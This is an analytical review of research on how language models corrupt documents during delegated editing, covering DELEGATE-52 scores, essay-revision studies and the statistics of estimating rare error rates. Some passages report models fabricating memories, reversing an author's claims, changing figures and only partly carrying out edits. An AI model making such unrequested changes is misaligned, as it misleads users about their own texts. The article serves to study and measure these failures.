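The researchers call this the reconstruction score and report it on a scale of 0 to 100. Each round trip takes two interactions, one to make the edit and one to reverse it. In the main experiment, a model makes ten round trips in a row, or 20 interactions, and each trip starts from the result of the last. The score compares the current document with the original, so an early mistake keeps lowering the score unless the model happens to repair it.

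The test covers 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and fiction, with about six sets of documents in each. The documents are real, found online, and mostly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long. The model also receives several related files that it doesn't need, as it might in an office. Laban and colleagues tested 19 models, including these six.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
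|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The top three models lost an average of about 25 points over 20 interactions. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were nearly level after one round trip but 16 points apart after ten, so a short test can be a poor predictor of how a model will do in a long one.

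Results also varied widely by field. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. Seventeen of the 19 models met this standard for Python code, but the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met it in only 11 of the 52 fields.

A model could get a perfect score on this test by returning the document unchanged both times. To check for this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 classify about 12,400 steps by whether the tested model had attempted the edit. It found a full or partial attempt in 93.8% of them. But about one step in six was only a partial attempt, and a half-finished edit is easier to reverse, so the reported scores may be somewhat too high.

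### Rare large failures

In individual runs, a model often returned the document almost perfectly for several rounds and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single round trip. The averages in the table decline smoothly and don't show these sudden drops.

Laban and colleagues call a drop of at least 10 points a critical failure. Such failures accounted for 81% of the loss for GPT-5.4, 86% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and up to 97% for the weakest model. Over 20 interactions, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had at least one, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 55% for GPT-5.4. Stronger models did better mainly because they had fewer of these failures and had them later. With failures this uneven, a user could try a model on a few documents, see almost no damage and still be in for an unpleasant surprise. (A later section works out what this means for sample size.)

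Scores also fell further when the edits varied. GPT-5.4 finished with a score of about 87 after making and reversing the same edit ten times, but about 67 after a mixture of edits on the same documents. The researchers conclude that each new kind of edit introduces its own errors, while a model that repeats one edit settles into a fairly stable cycle.

Laban and colleagues counted the elements in each document, such as ledger entries or ingredients, to separate deletion from corruption, meaning content that is present but wrong. Suppose a ledger has 100 entries, 95 come back, and the reconstruction score is 0.80. The total loss is 0.20, of which 0.05 is deletion (the five missing entries) and the remaining 0.15 is corruption.

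By this measure, deletion caused 70% to 73% of the loss for the two weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano. It caused only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so most of their loss was corruption. This makes the stronger models' errors harder to notice, because a document with the right number of entries but several wrong amounts is harder to spot than one that has shrunk by half.

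The method can miss deletions when a model also invents entries. If a model drops five of 100 ledger entries and invents five others, the count is still 100, so the formula records no deletion and treats the whole loss as corruption.

### Why corruption is not the same as fabrication

Corruption includes much more than false claims, so these results don't show that the best models falsify a quarter of a document.

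In a separate analysis, Laban and colleagues labeled individual failures with 11 tags and sorted the tags into the same two groups. The corruption group included hallucination, mathematical errors, syntax errors, duplicated content, reordering and failure to carry out the reverse edit. A wrong sum in a ledger counts as a fabricated change because it alters a claim. But putting the entries out of order doesn't change the claims about who spent what, and a missing bracket may only prevent a program from reading the file. The totals for the two groups therefore don't show how many failures were fabricated changes.

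The score can also miss fabrications. Suppose the model adds a comment to one of the category files saying that the board approved an expense, then drops the comment when it merges the files. The final ledger would be perfect, but a user who stopped after the first edit would have a false statement in the file. The scoring programs may miss other fabrications because they compare only the contents they were written to extract. The 25-point loss therefore doesn't give a rate of fabricated changes, or even an upper limit on that rate.

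The choice of edits limits what the test can show about everyday revision. The researchers excluded requests to improve a paragraph's style, because such requests have many good answers and no exact reverse. They also excluded shortening, unless the instructions had the model keep a record of what it removed. DELEGATE-52 mostly tests whether models can reorganize or convert documents without damaging them. Polishing prose could be safer, because it requires moving less material, or more dangerous, because every sentence is open to change.

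Prose may be harder to preserve than structured data. In single round trips, GPT-5.2 scored lower on documents that read more like natural language and higher on repetitive ones such as tables and chemical records. The effects were small, and the analysis covered only one model.

### Scoring with general-purpose measures

Comparing embeddings or asking a model judge would take much less work than writing a scoring program for each of 52 fields. Laban and colleagues tried these alternatives on nearly 10,000 results and measured how closely each one's ranking of the documents matched the ranking from their own scores. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relationship.

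GPT-5.4, used as a judge, did best, with a correlation of 0.63. But this included easy cases, such as outputs that had lost most of the document. Among outputs within 20% of the original's length, its correlation fell to 0.47, so its scores accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the rankings. Simple measures of shared wording are cheaper and did almost as well on the same cases, with correlations of about 0.40.

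Measures of shared wording marked down documents for harmless rewording. Embeddings and model judges scored flawed documents too high, because a document with several serious mistakes can still look very much like the original. These inflated scores are the more worrying problem for anyone trying to detect fabricated changes.

The comparison assumes that the researchers' own scores are right. The researchers tested their programs by deleting parts of documents and checking that the scores fell at least in proportion, but they did not compare all the methods with human judgments of the same outputs. A low correlation therefore shows only that the methods disagree. It is still reasonable to trust the specialized programs more, since they check actual quantities and entries, though they surely have faults too.

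### Objections to DELEGATE-52

The most disputed result is that tools did not reduce the damage. GPT-5.4's final score was 71.5 without tools and 68.3 with them, and GPT-4.1's was 49.5 without tools and 40.4 with them.

The software developer Simon Willison objected on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, that the tools were too crude for a fair test of targeted edits. The model could read a file and write a file, which he described as "just round-tripping with an extra step". It had no commands for replacing or inserting a particular passage, like those in Anthropic's text editor tool. He argued that the results therefore reflected the software's design more than the models.

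This is a strong objection, though the models could avoid the problem by running Python code, since a short program can replace a single line and leave the rest alone. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 used code for about 40% to 45% of their edits and scored only about three points lower than without tools. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 used it for 10% to 15% and scored eight or nine points lower. Four models are too few to prove much, and the better ones differ in other ways too, but the pattern fits Willison's argument.

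Still, a replacement command might not have helped as much as he expected. Splitting a ledger into separate files means moving nearly every line, which is clumsy to do by replacing passages one at a time. Replacement is much better suited to copyediting, which this test did not include, so the result on tools gives writers little reason to avoid targeted edits.

Microsoft, where the three researchers work, later published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of long tasks with little human checking between steps. It also notes that the tool setup was simplified and that the measure of corruption did not include task completion or user satisfaction. A model could therefore make an edit that fully satisfied the user and still lose points for damage elsewhere in the document.

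Microsoft adds that commercial products can reduce such damage with verification steps and specialized tools. That is reasonable, but the clarification includes no product measurements to show how much these measures help. Microsoft also sells such products, so it had an obvious interest in softening the claim in the paper's title that delegation corrupts people's documents.

The headline figures can fairly be called the results of a stress test, since few people would have a model edit the same document 20 times without looking at it. But even in the first round trip, which involves only two edits, Laban and colleagues found critical failures in 6.5% of runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 14% with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Those rates are high enough to matter to someone who asks for a couple of changes to an important file.

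The test was also easier than real work in some respects. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4's final score fell from 91.4 for documents of about 1,000 tokens to 59.9 for documents of about 10,000, and many reports and contracts are longer than that. But removing the unneeded files raised GPT-5.4's score in the main test from 71.5 to 77.8, so a user can probably reduce the damage by supplying only the files the task requires.

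### Later models

Leading AI companies have released newer models since Laban and colleagues ran their experiments in spring 2026, but nobody seems to have published DELEGATE-52 scores for them. Scores had been rising fast up to that spring. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o finished at 14.7, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, finished at 71.5. Current models are likely to do better still, so the spring scores are a poor guide to how much damage current models cause.

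*TeXFix-Bench* (August 2026) tested models on a related task, repairing faulty source files from which a program builds a finished document. A repair usually counts as successful if the program runs without an error, but the researchers also measured how much of the document's text survived, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The median score was 1 for every model, so at least half of each model's successful repairs kept the text essentially intact. However, depending on the model, between 13.6% and 18.5% of successful repairs scored below 0.95, which means they had lost or altered a substantial part of the text. Results in DELEGATE-52 were also mostly clean, with a few bad ones.

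The percentage depends on the cutoff, and with 0.99 instead of 0.95, between 26.9% and 35.5% of the repairs fall short. Like the reconstruction score, this measure combines omissions with altered content, so it isn't a fabrication rate. The models best at getting a file to run were not always the best at preserving its text. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, had the third-highest success rate but preserved the text worst.

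*WordEval* (2026) tested eight systems that edit Microsoft Word files. The researchers built artificial documents so that they knew what each edit should change and what it should leave alone. Many systems had trouble with single operations, and even the strongest scored lower when it had to combine several edits in one document. The test checks the properties of a Word file more than the truth of its sentences, and its designers caution that the scores do not predict accuracy on ordinary documents.

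## Comparing collections of texts before and after revision

DELEGATE-52 left out requests to polish a paragraph, but researchers can study them by having a model revise many texts. They use a program to measure some property of each text before and after revision, such as the share of words that are pronouns, and then average the change. Every revision changes something, so the model's figures alone can't show whether its changes are unusual. If people have revised the same texts, the researchers can compare their changes with the model's.

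Abdulhai and colleagues used this design in their March 2026 paper and concluded that models alter an author's meaning even when the request is for light edits. (They also studied people who wrote essays with a chatbot's help and peer reviews written by models, but those parts have less to do with revision.)

### Eighty-six essays about self-driving cars

The essays come from a collection that predates ChatGPT. For *ArgRewrite V.2*, Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues (2022) recruited 86 people, mostly university students, and gave them all the same article on the pros and cons of self-driving cars. Each person wrote an opinion piece for or against the cars, received personal comments from an expert, and then wrote a second draft.

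Abdulhai and colleagues, who date the essays to 2021, gave the first drafts and the experts' comments to three models: OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, which the paper labels version 3.5 in some places and 4.5 in others. They used five kinds of instruction and also ran the models without the comments. All three companies have since released newer models.

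| Name in the study | What the prompt asked for |
|---|---|
| General | Revise the essay |
| Minimal | Rewrite the essay at a similar word count |
| Grammar | Revise the essay for grammar |
| Completion | Treat the text as a first paragraph and finish the essay |
| Expansion | Expand on the ideas with more detail and depth |

In the main text, Abdulhai and colleagues describe the "minimal" prompt as a request for only the necessary corrections, but the prompt in their appendix tells the model to rewrite the essay and limits only the length. A model could replace every sentence and still follow that prompt. The results for "minimal" edits are therefore weak evidence of how models behave when a user asks for only necessary corrections.

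With that prompt, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives than the first drafts and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. General revisions had similar effects, with adjectives up 57% to 90% and pronouns down 40% to 60%. When the writers revised their own essays, the share of any part of speech typically changed by less than 5%. The models also used more emotional vocabulary. In general revisions, positive words rose by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%. (The paper's introduction describes this as roughly doubling both, which is an exaggeration.)

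To measure how much of the vocabulary changed, the researchers used the Jensen-Shannon divergence. A program counts the words in each text and turns the counts into proportions, $P(w)$ for the original and $Q(w)$ for the revision. It then compares both with their average, $M(w)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

The result is 0 if the two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 1 if they have no words in common. If a text consists of ten different words and the revision swaps one of them for a new word, the divergence is 0.1. (Some programs report the square root instead, so values from different studies may not be comparable.)

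The writers' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.476, and many of GPT-5-mini's exceeded 0.7. For "minimal" edits, all three models averaged at least 0.57. Claude Haiku therefore replaced more vocabulary under the "minimal" prompt than under the general one, which suggests that its "minimal" edits were closer to rewrites.

The last main measure was the embedding shift. Abdulhai and colleagues computed an embedding, a long list of numbers, for each essay before and after revision. They then reduced each embedding to two numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of texts varies most. This let them plot each revision as an arrow from the first draft to the revised essay. The writers' arrows were short and pointed in many directions, while the models' were longer and mostly pointed the same way,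 toward a region with no human-written essays. A second embedding model showed the same pattern.

### What the experts' comments contributed

The comments covered the argument as well as the language, so a model told to revise for grammar also had a list of weaknesses in the essay's content. It is hard to say how the model should respond to that.

With expert comments, the reported embedding shift for grammar edits roughly tripled, from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5-mini. Abdulhai and colleagues argue that expert comments help to reduce the models' distortions. That may be true of general revisions, but these figures don't support it for grammar edits. Many of the changes in those edits that seem to go against the instructions may have been attempts to follow the expert's advice.

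This weakens one of the paper's main claims, that models change meaning substantially even when the user wants only grammar corrections. A user who pastes in an essay and asks for better grammar usually doesn't attach a critique of its reasoning. The runs without comments are closer to that situation, and their shifts were small. (Small shifts can still include a changed claim, of course.)

### Distance and meaning

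Both the word divergence and the embedding shift measure how far apart two texts are. To get from there to a change in meaning, one has to assume that distant texts make different claims and close ones make the same claims. For word counts, short invented examples are enough to show that this can fail:

| Original | Revision | Divergence | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The perks do not outweigh the cons | The cons do not outweigh the perks | 0 | Reversed |
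| Doctors bought cars | Physicians purchased automobiles | 1 | Same |

Counts of parts of speech have the same weakness. If a model changes "I believe self-driving cars are unsafe" to "Self-driving cars are unsafe", it removes a pronoun and presents an opinion as a fact. If it changes "They are expensive" to "The cars are expensive", it also removes a pronoun but doesn't change the claim.

Embeddings recognize synonyms better than word counts do, but a small change in an essay's embedding doesn't show that its meaning stayed the same. Kashefi and colleagues had trained annotators label what the writers changed between their first and second drafts. Of 1,627 labeled sentence revisions, 997 changed the content, and 154 of those concerned a claim. The writers had therefore changed a good deal of what their essays said, yet the essays' embeddings moved only a little on average.

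The common direction is also hard to interpret because every essay has the same topic. In the revisions that Abdulhai and colleagues print in full, GPT-5-mini often writes "autonomous vehicles" where the student wrote "self-driving cars". That habit, or a more formal tone, could move all 86 essays in the same direction without changing any argument. Because the arrows on the plot could reflect changes in wording alone, they can't establish that the models were steering the essays toward support for self-driving cars, as Abdulhai and colleagues suggest. Essays on 86 different topics would be a better test, because a shift toward one side of a single debate could no longer explain a common direction.

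In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) reached the opposite conclusion from a similar experiment, in which three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rewrote 300 personal stories. When asked to improve a story, all three shifted 13 measures of style in the same direction. First-person pronouns fell by about 9%, for example, and the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by about a third.

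To check whether the rewrites kept the stories' content, van Nuenen used the same kind of embedding as Abdulhai and colleagues. The similarity between stories and their rewrites averaged between 0.84 and 0.90, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Random pairs of texts averaged 0.22. Van Nuenen took this as confirmation that the models had mainly changed the style.

The two findings are compatible, because a model can change an essay much more than its author would and still leave it much closer to the original than to an unrelated text. But neither comparison shows whether the claims are the same. A story with one reversed fact would still look very similar to the original. Laban and colleagues found that embeddings scored badly damaged documents too high. Van Nuenen also found fewer words such as "because" and "therefore" in the rewrites. Some stories may have lost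 a causal claim, or the models may have expressed the cause in other ways. Someone would have to read the stories to find out.

Researchers could first calibrate the embedding distances with two edited versions of the same essays. One version would reverse a single claim in each essay, and the other would reword everything but keep every claim. If the reworded essays moved further from the originals than the essays with a reversed claim, which seems likely, the embedding shift would be a poor measure of changed meaning.

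### What the excerpts show

The paper's best evidence that models change an author's meaning is the excerpts it prints, which are in effect small case studies. In one, a student argues that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked for a grammar edit, reversed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also removed "perhaps" and added that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently.

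This is a serious altered claim, because the student thought the disadvantages were at least as great as the advantages, and the revision reverses that. The argument also becomes incoherent, since the country is unready for a technology whose drawbacks don't outweigh its benefits. The revision adds that the difficult transition would last until production costs fall. That may also be invented, but the paper prints only two sentences of the original, so the student could have discussed production costs elsewhere.

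The other excerpts are weaker evidence of fabrication. In a general revision, GPT-5-mini kept a student's conclusion in favor of the cars but dropped several opposing arguments and the remark that both sides had valid points, which is mostly omission. In an expansion, Gemini 2.5 Flash removed a joke about *Back to the Future*, which is mostly a loss of voice.

The appendix is more revealing because it includes whole essays. One begins with friends of the student's roommate swerving into a tree on their way to a birthday celebration. The student says the road was windy and slippery, then lists things that can affect drivers in general, such as tiredness and alcohol. GPT-5-mini's general revision states that impaired judgment and a lapse of attention helped cause this crash. Its "minimal" edit adds that the accident "has haunted me". In its expansion, the student remembers "how ordinary that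 trip felt", with laughter and distraction in the car, although the student was waiting elsewhere for the friends to arrive.

The essay doesn't support any of these additions, and the expert could hardly have supplied them. A request for more detail doesn't justify inventing memories. An author would notice these fabricated changes, but an outside reader would probably accept them.

The same essay also shows how a second draft by the author can help in judging a revision. The first draft is wary of self-driving cars but takes no position on whether society should adopt them. GPT-5-mini's general revision says that the author supports their continued development. In the student's own second draft, the author argues against popularizing them. The expert had presumably asked for a clearer position, and the model guessed one that the student didn't hold. (The student might have changed their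 mind between drafts, but the first draft gave the model no basis for its choice anyway.)

In another essay, a student put the price of a self-driving car at up to $100,000, and GPT-5-mini's "minimal" edit changed this to say that estimates sometimes reach "tens of thousands of dollars". None of the collection-wide measures would single out this change, because it affects only a few words in an essay of several hundred and the sentence is still about the cost of cars.

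The quantitative results show that these models changed the essays more than the writers did, and more uniformly, but the claim that they changed the meaning depends on reading individual cases. Abdulhai and colleagues write that models frequently changed the author's conclusion, but they don't report how many of the 86 essays this happened to, and they chose which excerpts to print. Three models each produced a grammar edit of every essay, or 258 revisions with the comments, and a few readers could compare all of those conclusions with the originals in a few days.

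### Hostility that readers can no longer detect

Measuring something specific that a reader needs from the text is more informative. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, asked how well a reader could judge a writer's attitude after a model had polished the message. They used collections of online comments, requests and short essays that people had already rated for six social signals: toxicity, politeness, emotional intensity, irony, empathy and distress. They also included topic and positive or negative sentiment as checks, since polishing shouldn't change those.

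The 2026 study tested older, fairly small open models: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen models from Alibaba. The main prompt asked the model to polish a message the user was about to send while keeping its meaning. For comparison, the researchers translated each message into German and back, which rewords a text without trying to improve it.

The "readers" were language models. Chen and Chen trained them to predict the human ratings from the original messages, then measured how closely the predictions followed the ratings before and after polishing. For toxicity, the correlation fell from 0.830 on the originals to 0.345 on Llama's versions, so the polished messages retained 42% of the signal.

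| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-14B | Translation and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens changed | 36% | 10% | 21% |
| Toxicity retained | 42% | 94% | 92% |
| Politeness retained | 67% | 97% | 89% |
| Distress retained | 86% | 101% | 98% |
| Emotional intensity retained | 93% | 98% | 93% |
| Empathy retained | 95% | 105% | 100% |
| Irony retained | 101% | 101% | 97% |

(Values above 100% mean that the reader did slightly better on the polished text.)

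The loss was greatest for the most hostile messages. Llama removed profanity from 82% of the messages that contained any, and repeated punctuation from 84%. In one example, a commenter predicts that "some drunk moron will start another one soon", and Llama reduced this to a statement that another incident is a matter of time. Along with the insult, Llama omitted the claim about who will be responsible, even though the prompt included an instruction to keep the meaning.

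If polishing made every message a little milder, a reader who knew that could adjust for it. Chen and Chen tested this by training a new reader on polished messages. Its correlation with the toxicity ratings rose from 0.345 to 0.533, which recovered 39% of the loss. For politeness, retraining recovered 54%. A general-purpose model that was only told the messages had been polished recovered just 6% of the toxicity loss. Chen and Chen conclude that most of the lost toxicity signal cannot be recovered, because a mildly rude message and a vicious one can come out as nearly the same text. A more capable reader, or one with more training data, might recover more.

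Polishing with a language model could make hostile messages much harder to find. In a simulation in which half of the senders polished their messages with Llama, a ranking by toxicity caught 73% of the most hostile senders who wrote unaided but only 6% of those who used Llama.

Many users will be glad to lose the hostility, and a milder tone is a fabricated change only if it adds an assertion. The study is still useful because readers can tell from a retention of 42% what kind of information disappeared, which they can't tell from an embedding shift of 0.3. The same method could test for altered claims if people rated, for example, how certain the writer was or whether the writer supported a proposal.

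The instruction also made a large difference. When the prompt asked only for corrections to grammar, spelling and punctuation and told the model to change nothing else, Llama changed 6% of tokens and Qwen3-14B changed 3%. At least 98% of each social signal remained. This fits the small shifts Abdulhai and colleagues found for grammar edits without expert comments. Chen and Chen did not test commercial models or have people read the polished messages, so both results need checking with the systems most people use.

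### Research papers before and after ChatGPT

Other studies look only at published texts to see whether they changed once language models became popular, without the unrevised versions that the studies above have. *Quantifying Contextual Hallucinations in NLP Research Papers* (Hossain, Mokarrama and Alhoori, 2025) compared 1,994 papers on language technology from 2020 to 2024, treating 2023 and 2024 as the period after language models came into wide use.

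A paragraph counted as inconsistent if it was incoherent or departed from the content or claims of the paper's abstract. A vote among five setups of two older language models determined the label for each of 36,422 paragraphs. A paper counted as inconsistent if it had at least one inconsistent paragraph. The number of inconsistent papers rose over the period, with a marked jump between 2022 and 2023.

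Part of that jump could come from the counting rule. Hossain and colleagues extracted about 17.5 paragraphs per paper for 2022 and 21.8 for 2023, and a paper with more paragraphs has more chances to be flagged. If the detector flagged 5% of paragraphs at random in both years, it would flag about 59% of the 2022 papers ($1-0.95^{17.5}$) and 67% of the 2023 papers ($1-0.95^{21.8}$), even with no change in the writing. The researchers also grouped papers by the percentage of paragraphs that were inconsistent, which largely avoids this problem, and again found more inconsistency in the later years.

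The detector's accuracy is a larger concern. It agreed with human labels on 85 of 100 test paragraphs, so an average paper from 2023 would have about three wrong labels. Because a single flagged paragraph is enough for a paper to count as inconsistent, these errors could account for many of the cases. The researchers also trained some of the setups on paragraphs into which a model had inserted irrelevant sentences, which are much cruder changes than a different sample size or a missing "may".

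Hossain and colleagues then tried to identify which of the inconsistent paragraphs from 2023 and 2024 were machine-written. Three language models scored each paragraph on features such as predictable wording and a lack of natural flaws. This method classified at least one inconsistent paragraph as AI-written in 86% of the inconsistent papers from 2023 and 76% of those from 2024. The reported accuracy of 82% measures agreement with people who applied the same criteria and also didn't know who had written the paragraphs.

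Hossain and colleagues ran the test only on the later papers, so its rate of false alarms is unknown. They could have estimated that rate by running the same test on the inconsistent paragraphs from 2020 to 2022, which they assume people wrote. If the test had labeled many of those as AI-written too, the later percentages would mean very little.

Even a perfect detector of machine-written text couldn't show that revision caused an inconsistency. The author might have asked a model to draft or translate the paragraph. The inconsistency might also have been in the author's draft, and a model that polished the paragraph faithfully would have kept it. Papers can also change from one year to the next for other reasons. If a conference began to require a limitations section, for example, papers would gain paragraphs that legitimately depart from the claims in their abstracts. To attribute an inconsistency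 to machine revision, researchers would need both the draft the author gave the model and the text it returned, which published papers don't include.

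## What a few cases and an error rate can each establish

Suppose a writer has kept a draft, the instruction and the text that a model returned, and the returned text describes an experiment that isn't in the draft. Comparing them proves that the model can invent an experiment during a revision, but doesn't show whether this happens in one paragraph in ten or one in a million.

Collecting more cases doesn't help if people collect them because something went wrong. A list of 50 fabrications gives the numerator of an error rate. The denominator is the number of revisions those 50 came from, including all the uneventful ones that nobody wrote about. (A published percentage can have a similar problem, as with the 78.4% in *DocMEdit*, which is a share of faulty outputs only.)

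### What a single case can refute

Flyvbjerg's influential *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (2006) disputes the common view that nobody can generalize from a single case. One of its arguments uses Karl Popper's example that a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. Flyvbjerg thinks close study is good at finding black swans, because what looks white at first often turns out to be black. This applies well to revised text, where a fluent paragraph about a nonexistent experiment looks fine until someone checks it against the original.

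He also argues that a well-chosen case can support conclusions about many others. A clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents caused brain damage in workers looked for a workplace that had followed all the safety rules, which Flyvbjerg calls a critical case. Any damage there would probably also occur at more careless firms. In revision, a critical case might be a short, self-contained paragraph that needs one comma, with an instruction to correct the punctuation and change nothing else. If a model changed a number in that paragraph, it would probably do so in longer texts with looser instructions too.

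It is hard to tell which cases are easy. Flyvbjerg admits that he chose the Danish city of Aalborg as a critical case for a study of urban planning, then realized halfway through that its unusually strong business lobby meant it wasn't one. This is harder with language models, because a paragraph that looks easy to a person may not be easy for a model.

Sarmiento, Whelan and Sprenger (2018) raise the more basic objection in *Case Studies and Popperian Falsification* that one observation can refute a claim only if the claim covers every case. The Spanish version of their paper gives the example that smokers are more likely than nonsmokers to develop lung cancer. A nonsmoker with lung cancer may weaken that claim but can't refute it.

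This seems right, and it greatly limits what a single counterexample can show. Few people who know these systems would say that a model never invents anything. They would say that it rarely does, and one invention, or even several, may not disprove that. A single case is more useful for testing a promise about software, such as a company's claim that its editing tool can't change text outside the user's selection. One altered sentence elsewhere would disprove that claim.

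Flyvbjerg writes that large samples are essential for showing how common something is. He and his critics disagree more about bias. He argues that case studies tend to overturn researchers' expectations, and his evidence is largely case researchers' reports about their own work. Lukka, Wirén and Rosendahl (2019), in *Misunderstandings about misunderstandings*, call his argument "blatantly wrong" and warn that close, lasting contact with the people under study can make bias worse. Their objection is convincing when toolmakers judge their own tool, as in the Manubot study.

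### Finding a cause in one or two cases

A case can also suggest why an error happened, but testing that explanation takes more runs than people may expect. Sekhon (2004), in *Quality Meets Quantity*, examines the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of comparing two cases that differ in only one respect. If the effect occurs in only one of them, the researcher concludes that the difference caused it. Sekhon points out that this works only if the cause always produces the effect and there is no measurement error.

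A language model that picks its words partly at random doesn't meet the first condition. Suppose it invents something in a certain paragraph on 20% of runs, whether or not the prompt includes keywords. A researcher runs the prompt once with keywords and once without. The chance that only the run with keywords contains an invention is $0.2 \times 0.8$, or 16%. In those cases, the keywords would appear to have caused the invention even though they had no effect.

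Repeated runs solve this problem. If removing the keywords really cut the rate from 20% to 5%, a researcher would need about 75 runs under each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

### How many paragraphs to read

Finding nothing wrong in a few revisions is only weak evidence that a model rarely fabricates changes. If a model makes a fabricated change in a share $p$ of paragraphs, and the errors are independent, the chance of seeing at least one in $n$ paragraphs is $1-(1-p)^n$. At a rate of 1%, a reader who checks 30 paragraphs has only a 26% chance of seeing one, and would need to check 299 to have a 95% chance.

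The same formula applies to the rare large failures in DELEGATE-52. Laban and colleagues found such failures in 6.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's first round trips. A user who tried ten documents under the same conditions would have about an even chance of seeing none, and would need 45 documents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Turning the formula around shows what a clean result can rule out. If a reader finds no errors in $n$ paragraphs, the 95% upper bound is the error rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

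$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), because some were claiming to have had no deaths or complications. They recommend the rule only for samples of more than 30.

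| Paragraphs with no errors found | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

So a model that made no errors in 20 paragraphs could still have an error rate of nearly 14%. This is the highest rate that is still plausible given that result, which doesn't mean it is likely.

In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) criticize people who treat the bound as an estimate. They use an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, in which 167 patients receive a new dye for medical scans and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. But the older dye caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, so a rate near 1.8% was implausible from the start. When they combined the new data with that earlier knowledge, they put the upper bound at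 0.11%.

Their approach makes sense if researchers have already measured a very similar model on similar texts. For a new model and a new kind of document, they may not have such knowledge, and a guess could change the answer a lot. Winkler and his colleagues show that even standard ways of representing ignorance give very different results here. With no events in 20 trials, the upper bound can be anywhere from nearly zero to 13.3%, depending on which of these the researcher picks.

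When readers find no errors, the strength of that evidence also depends on how well they can spot them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for adverse effects as well as how many patients they studied. If readers catch only 60% of fabricated changes and find none in 100 paragraphs, the upper bound on the error rate rises from 3% to about 5%.

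### Sentences, paragraphs and documents

The same errors can look trivial or alarming depending on whether the error rate is calculated per sentence, per paragraph or per document. Suppose a model revises 100 documents, each with 60 paragraphs of four sentences, and 60 of the 6,000 paragraphs contain one fabricated change each.

| Unit | Number checked | Number with an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
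| Sentence | 24,000 | 60 | 0.25% |
| Paragraph | 6,000 | 60 | 1% |
| Document, if the errors are independent | 100 | About 45 | 45% |
| Document, if the errors come in groups of 12 | 100 | 5 | 5% |

A company could accurately advertise that 99.75% of its model's sentences are free of fabrications, while a critic could accurately warn that nearly half of the documents contain one. If the errors are independent and each document has 240 sentences, about 45% of documents will contain at least one fabrication ($1-0.9975^{240}$). The rate per document is usually more useful to an author, who is responsible for the whole text, but it is hard to interpret without the documents' length.

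The 45% figure assumes that one error in a document does not make another more likely. If a model's errors tend to cluster in the same documents, as in the last row, fewer documents contain errors and 45% is far too high.

Clustering also makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. If errors come in groups of 12, 95% of documents have none, so a reader who checks 30 paragraphs from one document has at most a 5% chance of seeing an error. Checking one paragraph from each of 30 documents restores the 26% chance.

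The upper bound can be even more misleading. Suppose a reader checks ten whole documents, 600 paragraphs in total, and finds no errors. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.5% of paragraphs. But if errors cluster by document, the reader has only ten observations, and finding no errors in ten is consistent with up to 26% of documents being affected. If each affected document had 12 bad paragraphs out of 60, about 5% of all paragraphs would be bad, ten times the first bound.

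Clustering affects ordinary error rates in the same way. Under these assumptions, 600 paragraphs from ten documents estimate the rate about as precisely as 50 independent paragraphs would. Reading a few paragraphs from each of many documents is therefore usually better than reading a few documents in full. However, the reader may then miss contradictions between distant parts of a text.

### A large sample of bad measurements

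People can read a few hundred paragraphs closely, while a model judge can grade a million. The larger sample removes most of the random error but doesn't correct the judge's own mistakes.

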